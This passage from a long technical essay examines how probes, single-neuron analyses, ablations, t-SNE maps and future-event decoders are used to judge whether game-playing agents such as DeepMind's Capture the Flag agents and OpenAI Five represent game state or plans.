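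Reward prediction and pixel control both encourage the network to store some of the information that the probes later looked for. The agent's rewards come from events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, so reward prediction teaches the network to recognise when these events are about to happen. Pixel control encourages it to represent how the view is about to change. Pixel control also draws on the same internal variable as the policy, so it can directly affect what the LSTMs store. The slow LSTM is also trained to predict up to 1.3 seconds ahead. A forecast over such a short time could be in the hidden state because of this training, even if the agent never used it to choose an action.

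What a probe finds can depend on an agent's auxiliary tasks as well as on what the agent needs for its main task. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) trained agents to explore three-dimensional rooms containing coloured objects, then trained a decoder to answer English questions about the rooms from the agents' internal states. Training the decoder did not change the agents. The decoder could recover knowledge of the room from agents trained with SimCore, a method that makes an agent predict its future observations. It could not do so for agents trained without a predictive task or with CPC|A, another predictive method.

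The auxiliary tasks cannot explain why the FTW agent scored 91% and the self-play agent 70%, because both agents trained on them. But the difference between the trained and untrained FTW agents combines the effects of the auxiliary tasks with those of playing for reward, and the published comparisons do not separate the two.

### Football and the raw observation

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on their football agents and added a baseline, a linear probe on the raw observations. For each feature of the current game, they compared this baseline with two probes on the LSTM's state, one linear and one nonlinear (a small two-layer neural network). The baseline received five consecutive observations, covering about an eighth of a second, so that it also had access to velocities and a little recent history.

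The researchers used 500,000 moments from 512 matches and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on the yes cases and its accuracy on the no cases. Guessing scores 50% on both balanced accuracy and AUC, but the measures otherwise differ, so the football percentages are not directly comparable with those from Capture the Flag. The table below shows some of the results.

| Feature | Raw observation, linear | LSTM state, linear | LSTM state, nonlinear |
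|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is closest to the ball | 65% | 88% | 88% |
| Teammate is closest to the ball | 62% | 84% | 85% |
| Ball is within 2 m of the opponents' goal | 77% | 96% | 98% |
| Shooting | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| Agent is in its own half | 55% | 74% | 79% |
| Agent is on the ground | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Dribbling | 63% | 65% | 74% |
| Teammate is on the ground | 87% | 79% | 81% |
| An opponent is on the ground | 85% | 68% | 69% |

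Across the 39 features with published scores, the average is 69% for the raw observation, 80% for the linear probe on the LSTM and 83% for the nonlinear one. The linear probe did better on the LSTM's state than on the raw observation for 36 of the 39 features. The largest gain, 23 percentage points, was for whether the agent is the player closest to the ball. Knowing this helps teammates divide up work, since one player can go for the ball while the other moves into space.

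#### What the gains measure

Most of these gains do not mean that the LSTM holds information missing from the observation. For example, the raw baseline scored 75% and the LSTM probe 92% on whether the agent is within two metres of the ball, even though the agent's observation contains the ball's exact position. If x and y are the ball's coordinates relative to the agent, the ball is within two metres when x² + y² ≤ 4, which is the inside of a circle. A linear probe on x and y can only divide the pitch with a straight line, so it cannot separate the inside of the circle from the outside. The network has turned the coordinates into something closer to a distance, which a linear probe can read.

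Liu and colleagues interpret the gains to mean that the agent's representation has been shaped to make these features easily accessible. The study does not include a nonlinear probe on the raw observations, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from a change of format and how much from memory. For a feature such as which half the agent is in, the position of the goalposts already determines the answer, so a good enough nonlinear probe on the observations should come close to 100%. The nonlinear probe on the LSTM reached only 79%. The LSTM state therefore seems to make this fact easier to read but to lose some of its precision.

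The football table also lacks an untrained network, which the Capture the Flag study has. A random network can produce some of the same gain because its units combine the coordinates in many nonlinear ways, and a weighted sum of enough units can approximate a circle. An LSTM with random weights might therefore also beat the raw baseline on "within two metres of the ball". The Capture the Flag study lacks a raw-observation baseline, so neither study can show that training gave the network a feature that was hard to read from both the raw observation and an untrained hidden state.

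Unlike the Capture the Flag researchers, Liu and colleagues randomly divided individual moments, rather than whole matches, between the training and test sets. Their 500,000 moments were about two-thirds of all those in the 512 matches, so a test moment often had a neighbour in the training set only 30 milliseconds away. A linear probe has too few weights to memorise much of such a large dataset, so this overlap probably had little effect on its scores for common features. The overlap could have raised the scores for rare events, which may come from a few matches, and the scores of the nonlinear probe. The small standard deviations come from five random divisions of one dataset, so they do not show how much the scores would vary between matches or between separately trained agents.

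#### Features left alone or lost

The agent's own falls were easy to detect from both the raw observation (98%) and the LSTM (99%). For dribbling, the linear score rose only from 63% to 65%, but the nonlinear probe reached 74%, so the LSTM apparently contained more information about dribbling than a linear probe could find. The nonlinear probe did significantly better than the linear one on 16 of the 39 features. Liu and colleagues call the representation efficient because a simple linear probe can recover most of the information in it. The averages of 80% and 83% support this as a general description, but it does not hold for every feature.

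Two features became clearly harder to decode. The score for a teammate on the ground fell from 87% to 79%, and for an opponent on the ground from 85% to 68%. The score for a teammate intercepting the ball also fell, but it varied too much between splits of the data for the drop to mean much. The nonlinear probe recovered only one or two percentage points of the losses for fallen players, so the LSTM had probably discarded some of the information instead of storing it in a nonlinear form.

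Liu and colleagues suggest that a fallen teammate may matter less to the agent's behaviour. This is plausible, since training image networks suppressed features that the task did not need. The result for fallen teammates also helps in interpreting the other scores, because it shows that the LSTM does not simply pass on everything it receives. This gives some reason to think that training favoured the features the LSTM makes clearer.

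This selection is stronger evidence about the policy in football than it would be in Capture the Flag, where the policy and the value function share a memory. The football agents estimate future reward using a separate network with its own parameters, so information in the policy's LSTM is less likely to be there only because it helps with that estimate. Training can still leave useless information in a network, especially as a by-product of a useful calculation.

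### What "knowledge" means in these studies

Both teams define knowledge as what a linear probe can recover accurately from the hidden state, but neither sets a minimum accuracy, so it is unclear whether the self-play agent's 70% for stray flags counts as knowledge. In football, if the definition applied to any list of numbers, the raw observation would oddly count as having better knowledge of a fallen teammate than the agent does. Liu and colleagues avoid this by saying only that such information is easily accessible from the observation. That wording would also suit the LSTM, since the probe does the same thing in both cases.

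In DeepMind's account for general readers, Jaderberg and colleagues go further, writing that the agents "effectively develop an intuition for CTF". The probes support a narrower conclusion, that the hidden state contains information about flags, bases and players that a weighted sum can read. This is a substantial finding for an agent that started with pixels. But an intuition for the game would also have to guide play, and the probes do not test whether the agents use this information when they act.

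Researchers who study board games have the same concern. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues examine an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They combine probes with tests of the agent's behaviour because a network may encode a concept without using it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson examine the method in chess and note that theoretical and empirical work has questioned its reliability.

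Liu and colleagues ran one test, separate from their probes, of what affects the football policy. They moved a single object, such as the ball or a teammate, to a random position at the start of a match and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen below 5 and 10, respectively.

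The trained policy therefore depends on the teammate's position much more than it did early in training. This makes it more likely, but does not establish, that features such as "teammate is closest to the ball" affect the agent's actions. Changing the teammate's position in the observation alters many internal variables at once, so the result cannot show which of them changed the action. The researchers also measured the effect on the first step of a match, with the LSTM in a random state, so the test does not involve anything the agent had remembered.

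They could have tested whether the agent uses a particular feature by altering its hidden state with the probe's weights, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. If the agent relies on the feature "teammate is closest to the ball", pushing its hidden state towards "yes" while the teammate is far from the ball should make the agent leave the ball and move into space. This result would show that the feature affects the agent's behaviour, but not that it represents a goal or plan rather than the state of the game.

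## Single neurons and maps of activations

A linear probe uses every number in the hidden state, so a high score does not show whether one neuron encodes a fact or many do. To examine this, researchers can search for single neurons that encode a fact on their own, or draw a map that places similar hidden states close together. Jaderberg and colleagues used both methods on the FTW agent, as did Liu and colleagues on their football agents.

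### The search for selective neurons

Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 matches against Bot 3, a scripted opponent of middling skill. Each match lasted 4,500 time steps, for a total of 450,000. For each feature, they then fitted a decision tree with a single split, which predicts "yes" when one neuron's activation is on one side of a cut-off and "no" when it is on the other. The fitting procedure chooses the neuron and cut-off that separate the yes and no cases most cleanly. If the tree was right at more than 97% of the time steps, the researchers called the neuron "distinctly selective".

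The FTW agent had four highly selective neurons, and an agent trained by self-play on the game's standard points had two. One of the FTW neurons was active when the agent's teammate held the flag. In their account for general readers, Jaderberg and colleagues also describe a neuron that is active when opponents have taken the agent's flag.

After 45,000 training games, the information was already in the hidden state, but it was spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron carried it. The agent overtook strong human players around the same time (at roughly 180,000 games), but the timing does not show that either change caused the other.

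### The base-rate problem

If a feature is true 3% of the time, a tree that always predicts "no" is 97% accurate without using any neuron. The table shows how quickly the threshold becomes less informative as a feature becomes rarer.

| Share of time the feature is true | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Share of "yes" moments that a 97% accurate tree could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | up to 6% |
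| 11% | 89% | up to 27% |
| 5% | 95% | up to 60% |
| 3% | 97% | up to 100% |

The number of flags captured allows a rough estimate for the teammate neuron. In a 300-second match, 3% of the time is 9 seconds. In the tournament with human players, a team of two FTW agents captured 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans, so it must have averaged at least 16. If the teammate made half of these captures, it carried the flag home eight times. Those carries would add up to 9 seconds only if each lasted about 1.1 seconds.

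That is implausibly fast. When Jaderberg and colleagues had two FTW agents play fetch, a version of the game without opponents, the pair captured 37 flags per match, or one every 8 seconds. If they could carry a flag home in about a second, they should have captured many more. If a carry took a more realistic four seconds, the teammate would hold the flag for 32 seconds, or 11% of the match, and always answering "no" would score only 89%. The games in the neuron analysis were against Bot 3 rather than humans, but FTW agents won nearly all of them, so captures were probably common there too, and the teammate neuron seems to be a real finding.

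The finding about the neuron for the agent's own flag is less certain. Bot 3 is a weak opponent, and FTW agents tag accurately, so the bots may have held the flag only briefly. If they held it twice per match for four seconds each time, that would be 2.7% of the time, and a tree that always answered "no" would pass on accuracy. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted how active each neuron was in different game situations. Such a plot is a better check than accuracy because a neuron that ignored the feature would be equally active whether the feature was true or false.

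Base rates also complicate the comparison of four neurons with two. The researchers tested each agent on its own matches, and a stronger agent loses its flag less often. This makes the feature "an opponent has our flag" rarer and the 97% threshold easier to reach. Stronger teams also hold the opponents' flag more often, which makes the threshold harder to reach for the feature that a teammate has the flag. The threshold is therefore unlikely to explain why the teammate neuron appears late.

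### What the neurons respond to

Saliency analysis shows which parts of the image affect a neuron at a given moment. For the pixel in row i and column j, the researchers computed

S_ij = ‖∂f / ∂x_ij‖₁

where f is the neuron's activity and x_ij holds the pixel's three colour values. S_ij is large when a tiny change in that pixel would change the neuron's activity a great deal.

Jaderberg and colleagues show one example for the neuron that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag. At first the neuron was most sensitive to the part of the image that showed the opponent carrying the flag. Two time steps later, it was sensitive to both opponents. Two steps after that, when the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, it was sensitive to the on-screen information instead, which includes the status of the flags.

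A detector should behave this way. The carrier and the status display look very different, but both are evidence about who has the flag, and the neuron was sensitive to whichever was informative at the time. Jaderberg and colleagues compare the teammate neuron to concept cells, neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or thing across very different images. That comparison is about recognition and does not imply that the neuron represents a goal of the agent.

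The saliency result has limits even as evidence that the neuron is a detector. It covers one situation, and the gradient measures only the effect of the current image, not the effect of what the LSTM had stored from earlier ones. The result also concerns only what drives the neuron, and whether the neuron is part of a plan depends on how the rest of the network uses its activity.

#### Why a planner might need them

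Compact variables could still be a sign of planning. An agent choosing between escorting its teammate home and tagging an opponent would need information about whether the teammate had the flag. A single neuron that is clearly on or off would make that information easy for later calculations to use. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the compressed representation "enabled" the agents' complex behaviour, which would make the neurons part of the cause of that behaviour.

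However, such a neuron would be just as useful to an agent acting from a fixed habit, and a plan need not be compact, since the Sokoban agent's plan was spread across the squares of the board. Finding a fact in one neuron is therefore weak evidence for either account over the other.

In football, the best candidate for something more than a detector is a neuron that Liu and colleagues found to be selective for "shooting", an action of the agent itself. They also found one for "agent is on the ground", but this was already easy to read from the raw observation, so the neuron may just pass on what the agent senses about its body. The shooting neuron could reflect a decision to shoot or only the movement under way. There would be evidence that it represents a plan if it became active well before the foot reached the ball and activating it artificially made the agent line up a shot. Liu and colleagues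 tested only whether its activity identified shots.

### Switching neurons off

The usual way to find out whether a network uses a neuron is ablation, which means fixing the neuron's activity at a constant value and seeing what changes. Jaderberg and colleagues did not ablate any of the selective neurons, although two of the researchers, Ari Morcos and Neil Rabinowitz, had recently worked on a study that gave reason to do so. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how selective the units of image classifiers were for particular classes of image, then ablated them one at a time. In networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image set, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was −0.43, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In networks that classified handwritten digits, the correlation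 was close to zero (0.095).

These results come from image classifiers, and Morcos and colleagues note that they tested selectivity for classes, not features. The choice of measure also matters. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one selective unit could badly reduce accuracy for a single class, which an average over all classes can hide. The agent's win rate could hide the effect of the teammate neuron in the same way. A better measure would be what the agent does while its teammate has the flag.

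Even if ablation had no effect, the agent might still use the information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating single units can mislead when other units carry the same information. This is plausible for the FTW agent, which spread the information over many neurons earlier in training and may have kept some of that code. Selective neurons may also be unnecessary for good performance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training and found that networks did not need it. An agent with four such neurons is therefore not necessarily a better or more deliberate player than one with two.

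#### Sharper tests from other games

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), which examines a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, shows what a convincing test could look like. The researchers collected 1,000 positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit left, and ablated the neurons associated with one of the cells. The probability of the correct digit for that cell fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose only slightly. The second cell serves as a control, because general damage to the network would have affected both. In Capture the Flag, the equivalent would be to ablate the teammate neuron and check whether the agent's response to its teammate's captures changes while its response to losing its own flag does not.

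*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) suggests a direct way to test the detector account. The researchers fitted decision trees to predict the activity of individual neurons in a network trained on the board game Othello, then replaced whole groups of neurons with the trees' outputs. The network still predicted valid moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activity. The trees had therefore captured most of what the network used those neurons for.

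Suppose a researcher replaced the teammate neuron with a switch that was on exactly when the teammate held the flag. If the agent played as before, it would be using the neuron only to detect whether the teammate held the flag. If the agent played worse, the neuron's activity must have carried other information that the agent used, such as how soon the teammate was likely to reach home.

Even a large effect needs careful interpretation when the policy and the value function share a network, as they do in the FTW agent. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that plays Pong with only three active neurons in one layer. One of them was almost useless for distinguishing the actions "up", "down" and "stay", yet ablating it cut the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4. The paper attributes this to the neuron's role in estimating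 future reward, but that explanation seems incomplete, because a trained agent of this kind does not use its value estimate to choose actions. The policy must also have been using the neuron, perhaps in combination with the other two. A neuron can therefore be essential to an agent's play even when its activity barely predicts the next action.

None of these experiments involves a neuron that stands for a goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* comes closer. It studies an agent in a maze with four arms and a different object in each. Adding the same number to the activity of every neuron in one layer was enough to send the agent to a different object, so a very simple variable can affect which target an agent pursues. The Capture the Flag and football studies did not test their selective neurons this way, by changing activations and watching what the agent did.

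### How t-SNE draws a map

Both teams also used t-SNE to examine the hidden state as a whole. t-SNE plots each high-dimensional hidden state as a point on a flat map and is designed to keep close neighbours in the original data near each other.

It first turns distances into probabilities. If d_ij is the distance between hidden states i and j, the strength of j as a neighbour of i is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

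where the sum runs over all points k other than i. The width σ_i differs from point to point, so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The method averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the result to get p_ij. It then defines a similar quantity q_ij for the map, proportional to 1 / (1 + D_ij²), where D_ij is the distance between the two points on the map. Finally, it moves the points around to reduce the KL divergence

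Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The penalty is heavy when close neighbours end up far apart on the map, and light when distant points end up close together.

The map therefore shows fairly well which states are neighbours, but it is a poor guide to how far apart the groups are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The constant multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels.

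For example, suppose the data form two groups, with a squared distance of 1 between points in the same group and 4 between points in different groups. Points in different groups are then twice as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20. The groups have almost disappeared, but t-SNE produces the same map, with the same visible gap. Bergam and colleagues prove that any map with clear clusters could have come from data with arbitrarily weak ones. Their proof allows the data up to one fewer dimension than the number of points, which is far more than an LSTM has. The proof doesn't show that the agents' clusters are weak, only that a map can't establish that they are strong.

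t-SNE can also hide outliers and clusters. Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE map cannot show one point as extremely distant from all the others, and they find that outliers often end up inside ordinary clusters, so a rare but important kind of hidden state might go unnoticed. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples in which the map fails to show clusters that are present, and changing the settings does not solve the problem.

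### What the agents' maps show

Jaderberg and colleagues drew a t-SNE map of the FTW agent's hidden states and coloured each point by the game situation. The points clustered by the status of the flags, whether the agent was waiting to respawn, and the type of room it was in. t-SNE placed the points without using the colours. The self-play agent's map was less clearly clustered, especially by who held the flags.

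Part of this order may arise because consecutive hidden states almost always belong to the same situation, so even a short stretch of one match will tend to form a clump of one colour. Some may also come from the colours of the rooms and the flag display in the image. A map of an untrained network's hidden states, or of the images themselves, would have shown how much of the order training had added.

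Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison in football, mapping 200,000 moments once from the agent's raw observations and once from the LSTM's state. The LSTM map had clusters for combinations of features, such as who was closest to the ball and whether the agent had fallen, and the raw map had no similar clusters. The LSTM map also separated shooting from dribbling, although both involve kicking the ball. Because t-SNE can miss real clusters, their absence from the raw map would be weak evidence on its own. But most features were also easier to read from the LSTM with linear probes, so the two results support each other.

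Liu and colleagues also found that moments when the agent had fallen formed one compact cluster, while moments when its teammate had fallen were scattered. They suggest that this is because the agent behaves more predictably after its own fall, when it tries to get up. A difference in the agent's observations could produce the same pattern. Its own fall changes its measurements of its joints, orientation and acceleration at once, whereas it observes other players' bodies only through the positions of their hands, feet and pelvis.

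All these colours stand for facts about the present, so the maps show how activations are organised by the current game state. A map could provide evidence about plans if the researchers compared moments with the same flag status, room and view, and coloured them by what the agent did ten seconds later. Separate clusters would suggest that the hidden state contained information about the agent's later choice, although a remembered cue could also produce them. A probe would measure the separation more reliably than a picture.

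### Behaviour clusters and base camping

The Capture the Flag study contains a second set of clusters, which group the agents' behaviour but are easy to mistake for a finding about the network's internal activity. Jaderberg and colleagues cut matches into two-second clips of 30 time steps and described each step by 56 yes/no facts from the game engine, such as which room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate and where the flags were. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it, to reduce each clip to 128 numbers. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and treated each cloud as a type of behaviour.

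The model produced 32 types because the researchers gave it 32 clouds, so the number does not mean that the agent has 32 separate skills. The procedure does not use the agent's activations, so Jaderberg and colleagues could also apply it to human players, whose behaviour most resembled that of the FTW agent after 200,000 training games.

The mix of types changed during training. Following a teammate became very common midway and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end, as the agent's internal penalty for opponents' captures grew. The type that looks most like planning is "opponent base camping", in which an agent waits in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Among the agents studied, only those with both a fast and a slow LSTM did this.

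Camping seems to require foresight, because the agent goes to a place where there is nothing to pick up yet. It is also useful, because while one agent carries the flag home, the other can wait to take it again as soon as it reappears. This may partly explain why a pair of full FTW agents captured 37 flags per match in fetch, compared with 23 for a pair without the slow LSTM.

Reinforcement learning can produce camping without foresight during the match. At the rate of captures in fetch, the wait for the next flag would be at most about eight seconds, or 120 time steps. With the FTW agent's discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far away keeps 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 30% of its value, which is enough for training to reinforce staying. The trained policy would then need only a rule such as "in the opponents' base with the flag missing, stay here". Comparing agents with and without the slow LSTM shows that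 memory design affects whether camping develops, but not what the memory contains while an agent camps.

Jaderberg and colleagues connect behaviour to internal activity in one way, by marking where three of the behaviour types fall on the t-SNE map. But camping is defined as being in the opponents' base while their flag is away, and the map already groups hidden states by room and flag status. Camping would therefore occupy its own region of the map even if the agent had no plan to wait. Evidence of a plan would have to come from before the agent arrives. Its hidden states would have to differ between trips on which it will stay and wait and trips on which it will turn back, when the game looks the same in both cases.

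## Decoders that predict later events in OpenAI Five and other agents

Raiman and colleagues trained small networks to predict later events, such as which buildings a team would destroy, from OpenAI Five's hidden state. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The "future" questions in Capture the Flag covered at most the next 1.3 seconds.

Many researchers had expected long games to require hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses among routines that each last for many steps. OpenAI Five beat the world champions without this method, and Raiman and colleagues wanted to know what the network used instead. They conclude that it developed its own "macro-action representations and goals".

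### How the decoders work

Each decoder is a multi-layer perceptron, a small nonlinear network that takes the hidden state and outputs a number. Some decoders predict milestones, such as a character reaching a region of the map. A "team objective" means that the character's team destroys an enemy building, and an "enemy objective" means that the team loses one of its own. Other decoders predict gold, kills, deaths, the character's wealth relative to its teammates and the result of the match.

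OpenAI trained the decoders alongside the agent but blocked nearly all their errors from reaching the LSTM. Berner and colleagues mention one exception, the decoder for the match result, which influenced the LSTM with a very small weight. The building decoders therefore found information the LSTM already contained.

The training data came in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, so an event a minute away usually lay outside the slice. Raiman and colleagues got around this by defining the label for each step in terms of the next one:

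y_t = max(γ·y_{t+1}, x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the milestone happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and is multiplied by γ for each step further back, so an event T steps away has the label γ^T. The researchers used γ = 1 − 1/900, and a step lasts about 0.133 seconds.

| Time until the event | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
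| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
| 120 seconds | 900 | 0.37 |

At the end of a slice the next label is unknown, so the rule uses the decoder's own prediction instead, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose a tower falls 30 seconds after a slice ends. A well-trained decoder outputs about 0.78 at the boundary, so the first step of the slice gets the label 0.78 × γ²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.59, which is correct for an event 64 seconds away. Early in training the predictions at the boundary are poor. They improve first at moments close to the event, then at earlier ones. Value functions learn about distant rewards in the same way.

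Rewards such as kills can follow one another quickly, so the rule adds them up: y_t = γ·y_{t+1} + x_t. The rule applies no decay to the match result.

A milestone decoder's output combines how soon an event will happen with how likely it is. An output of 0.47 could mean that an attack is certain to happen in 90 seconds, or that there is a 61% chance of an attack in 30 seconds and a 39% chance of no attack. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading their building predictions as calibrated probabilities.

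### Results over 1,000 games

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using hidden states from different points in training. They converted each output to a yes-or-no prediction with a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games, then measured recall (the share of actual events that the decoder predicted) and the F1 score. Predictions of team objectives were best at about version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000.

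They also recorded when a decoder first correctly predicted each event, which was earlier for more heavily trained agents. This measure can overstate how early a decoder predicts events. If a decoder's output crossed the threshold at random, once a minute on average, it would cross at least once between 90 and 30 seconds before 63% of all events, and each crossing would look like an early correct prediction. The false alarms would lower the decoder's F1 score but would not reduce its measured lead time.

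The threshold also limits how early a prediction can come. With a threshold of 0.5, even an event certain to happen could not trigger a "yes" more than 83 seconds beforehand. Raiman and colleagues do not report their threshold, so the range of 30 to 90 seconds may partly reflect how they scaled the labels, and it does not directly measure how far ahead the network looks.

Raiman and colleagues separately analysed the lists of numbers the network uses to represent each possible action. They measured the cosine similarity of pairs of actions with similar functions, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average for all pairs stayed near 0.03, while the average for similar pairs rose well above this within about 5,000 training steps and levelled off at around 30,000 steps. The network had evidently learned that some actions are interchangeable,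 which would help an agent without plans as much as one that plans.

### Two games against the world champions

In April 2019, OpenAI Five won both games against OG, the reigning world champions. Raiman and colleagues ran the decoders on these games and drew the predictions as lines on the map, from each character to the buildings it would attack and the places it would reach within 60 seconds.

In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, the team was about to destroy them, and the decoders were also predicting an attack on towers inside the enemy base. The team attacked those base towers 29 seconds later.

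In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. Twenty-seven seconds later, the team had approached it, and the decoders also predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy character came to defend that tower, and the prediction disappeared.

These examples show that specific predictions can be decoded from the hidden state well before an attack. But Raiman and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and they say some predictions were wrong because the agent could not see everything and the opponents were unpredictable.

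### Events that the agent cannot be planning

The clearest problem with treating the decoders' success as evidence of plans is that they also predict enemy attacks. They can predict from OpenAI Five's hidden state which of its own buildings it will lose, even though the other team decides which to attack. Since the decoders succeed on events the agent did not plan, their success at predicting its own attacks cannot by itself show that it planned them.

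In self-play, the fall of a tower is a team objective for the attackers and an enemy objective for the defenders, although the labels differ slightly because a team objective concerns whether a particular character takes part. Yet predictions of attacks from the defenders' hidden states kept improving for more than 40,000 versions after predictions from the attackers' hidden states had stopped improving. If the decoders were mainly detecting the attackers' plans, one would expect the attackers' side to improve for longer.

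The agent also improved greatly after version 10,000. The versions used to compare win predictions came from Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch, and the other curves cover the same range of versions. Berner and colleagues give Rerun's skill rating as 210 at version 15,000 and 258 at version 54,000, on a scale where a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. So better play did not make the team's own attacks easier to predict. The agent's plans may still have improved, since stronger defenders may have made attacks harder to carry out and so harder to predict.

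The agent also does not plan its characters' deaths. In one sequence from the OG games, the death prediction rose as enemies chased a character, then fell as the character escaped. Raiman and colleagues say that such predictions help to explain whether an action is offensive or defensive. They may well help a spectator in this way, but here the character's actions prevented the predicted death, so the prediction did not reflect a plan to die.

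#### Why the hidden state would contain forecasts anyway

OpenAI Five's policy and value function share an LSTM, so the LSTM must contain a forecast of reward whether or not the policy uses it. Buildings account for much of that reward. Berner and colleagues list 2.25 points for each character when the team destroys an outermost tower and 6 for a barracks, compared with 5 for winning the match. Two-thirds of a building's reward is given gradually as the building loses health. The system also subtracts the other team's average reward, so losing a building lowers a team's reward.

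A good value estimate must therefore account for which buildings each side is likely to lose. This explains the success of both sets of decoders without assuming a plan.

The win predictor is a useful comparison because OpenAI did connect it to a planner. Before a match, teams take turns choosing characters. OpenAI computed the network's win prediction for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams from a pool of 17 characters, and a separate program searched through the possible choices and replies. In the first game against OG, the humans' first choice raised the predicted chance of an OpenAI win from 52.8% to 65.1%. The program plans in the full sense, since it selects a character by comparing the predicted consequences of different choices, while the network only supplies the forecasts.

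### What the observation already shows

Raiman and colleagues do not compare their decoders with an observation baseline, although OpenAI Five's observation is unusually informative. It contains the position, direction and recent health of every visible unit, including buildings. If five characters are walking towards a damaged tower, an attack is easy to predict from these numbers alone.

Some inputs nearly contain the answer. When a character is teleporting, the observation includes the coordinates of its destination, so a decoder could predict its arrival there by copying them. The observation also includes the assigned lane, or main route across the map, of each character on the team. During training, characters lost reward for every second in the wrong lane, so predictions of where a character will go early in the match could depend heavily on that input.

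The rules of Dota 2 narrow the possibilities further, because the towers in a lane become vulnerable in order, from the outermost to those in the base, so usually only a few can be attacked at any time. In the first OG game, the prediction moved from the middle towers to towers inside the base just as the middle ones were about to fall. A predictor with no access to the hidden state could have learned from past games to expect a team massed in the middle of the map to continue toward the base.

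The decoders are also nonlinear, so they may do some of the predicting, for example by learning which combinations of positions and tower health usually precede an attack. A baseline would need to train the same kind of decoder on recent observations instead of the hidden state. If the hidden state still gave better predictions, it would contain information missing from those observations, such as a memory of enemies who had gone out of view or a choice the agent had already made.

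OpenAI's replay analysis suggests another control. Researchers fed the first OG game to different versions of Rerun, which had not played in it, and recorded their win predictions. Later versions came close to the predictions of the OpenAI Five network that had played. A network can evidently forecast the result without having chosen any of the moves. Comparing attack predictions in the same way would be more revealing. If OpenAI Five's attacks could be predicted as well from Rerun's hidden state as from its own, there would be little reason to think that the decoders had detected a choice specific to the player. This test would be strongest with networks that play differently from OpenAI Five, since one with the same habits might form the same plan.

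### When a prediction disappears

Berner and colleagues use the decoders to ask whether the agent plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. They examine two moments in the first OG game when enemy characters arrived to defend a tower.

When two of OpenAI Five's characters began attacking the bottom tower, the decoders' predictions that they would help destroy it rose. Human players chased the characters away, and the predictions fell to zero. Half a minute later, the team's computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower. The decoders had therefore predicted the characters' own participation separately from the tower's fall, which is the sort of detail a plan would contain.

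All five of OpenAI Five's characters attacked a tower in the middle. Just before it fell, several human players arrived, and most of the five chased them away from the tower. The predictions for the characters that gave chase dropped.

Berner and colleagues describe the first case as a change of plan, but the drop would look the same if the network had only updated a forecast. A character that flees from stronger opponents is less likely to destroy a tower, whatever it had intended, so a good predictor should lower its estimate when the opponents appear. An opportunistic agent that attacks while it is safe, then flees or chases as the situation changes, would also produce both sequences.

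The timing could help distinguish these accounts. If the prediction dropped before a character turned away, the hidden state contained information about its next manoeuvre. Researchers would still have to rule out the defenders' arrival as the source of that information, perhaps by comparing these moments with others when similar defenders arrived but the team stayed. Defenders were also common in training, unlike the new walls in the Sokoban tests, so a learned response to them could plausibly explain the change.

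An intervention would be better evidence. The decoder's gradient shows which small changes to the hidden state would most increase its output, and a researcher could apply those changes during a match:

h′ = h + α·∇_h ŷ(h)

where ŷ is the decoder's prediction and α sets the size of the change. Pushing the hidden state towards "we will destroy the top tower" should send the team to that tower if the variable represents a plan. Pushing it towards "the enemy will destroy our top tower" should bring characters back to defend it if the agent uses the forecast. In the attacking case the agent would help to bring about the predicted event, while in the defending case it would try to prevent it. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

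### Consistent play from short gradients

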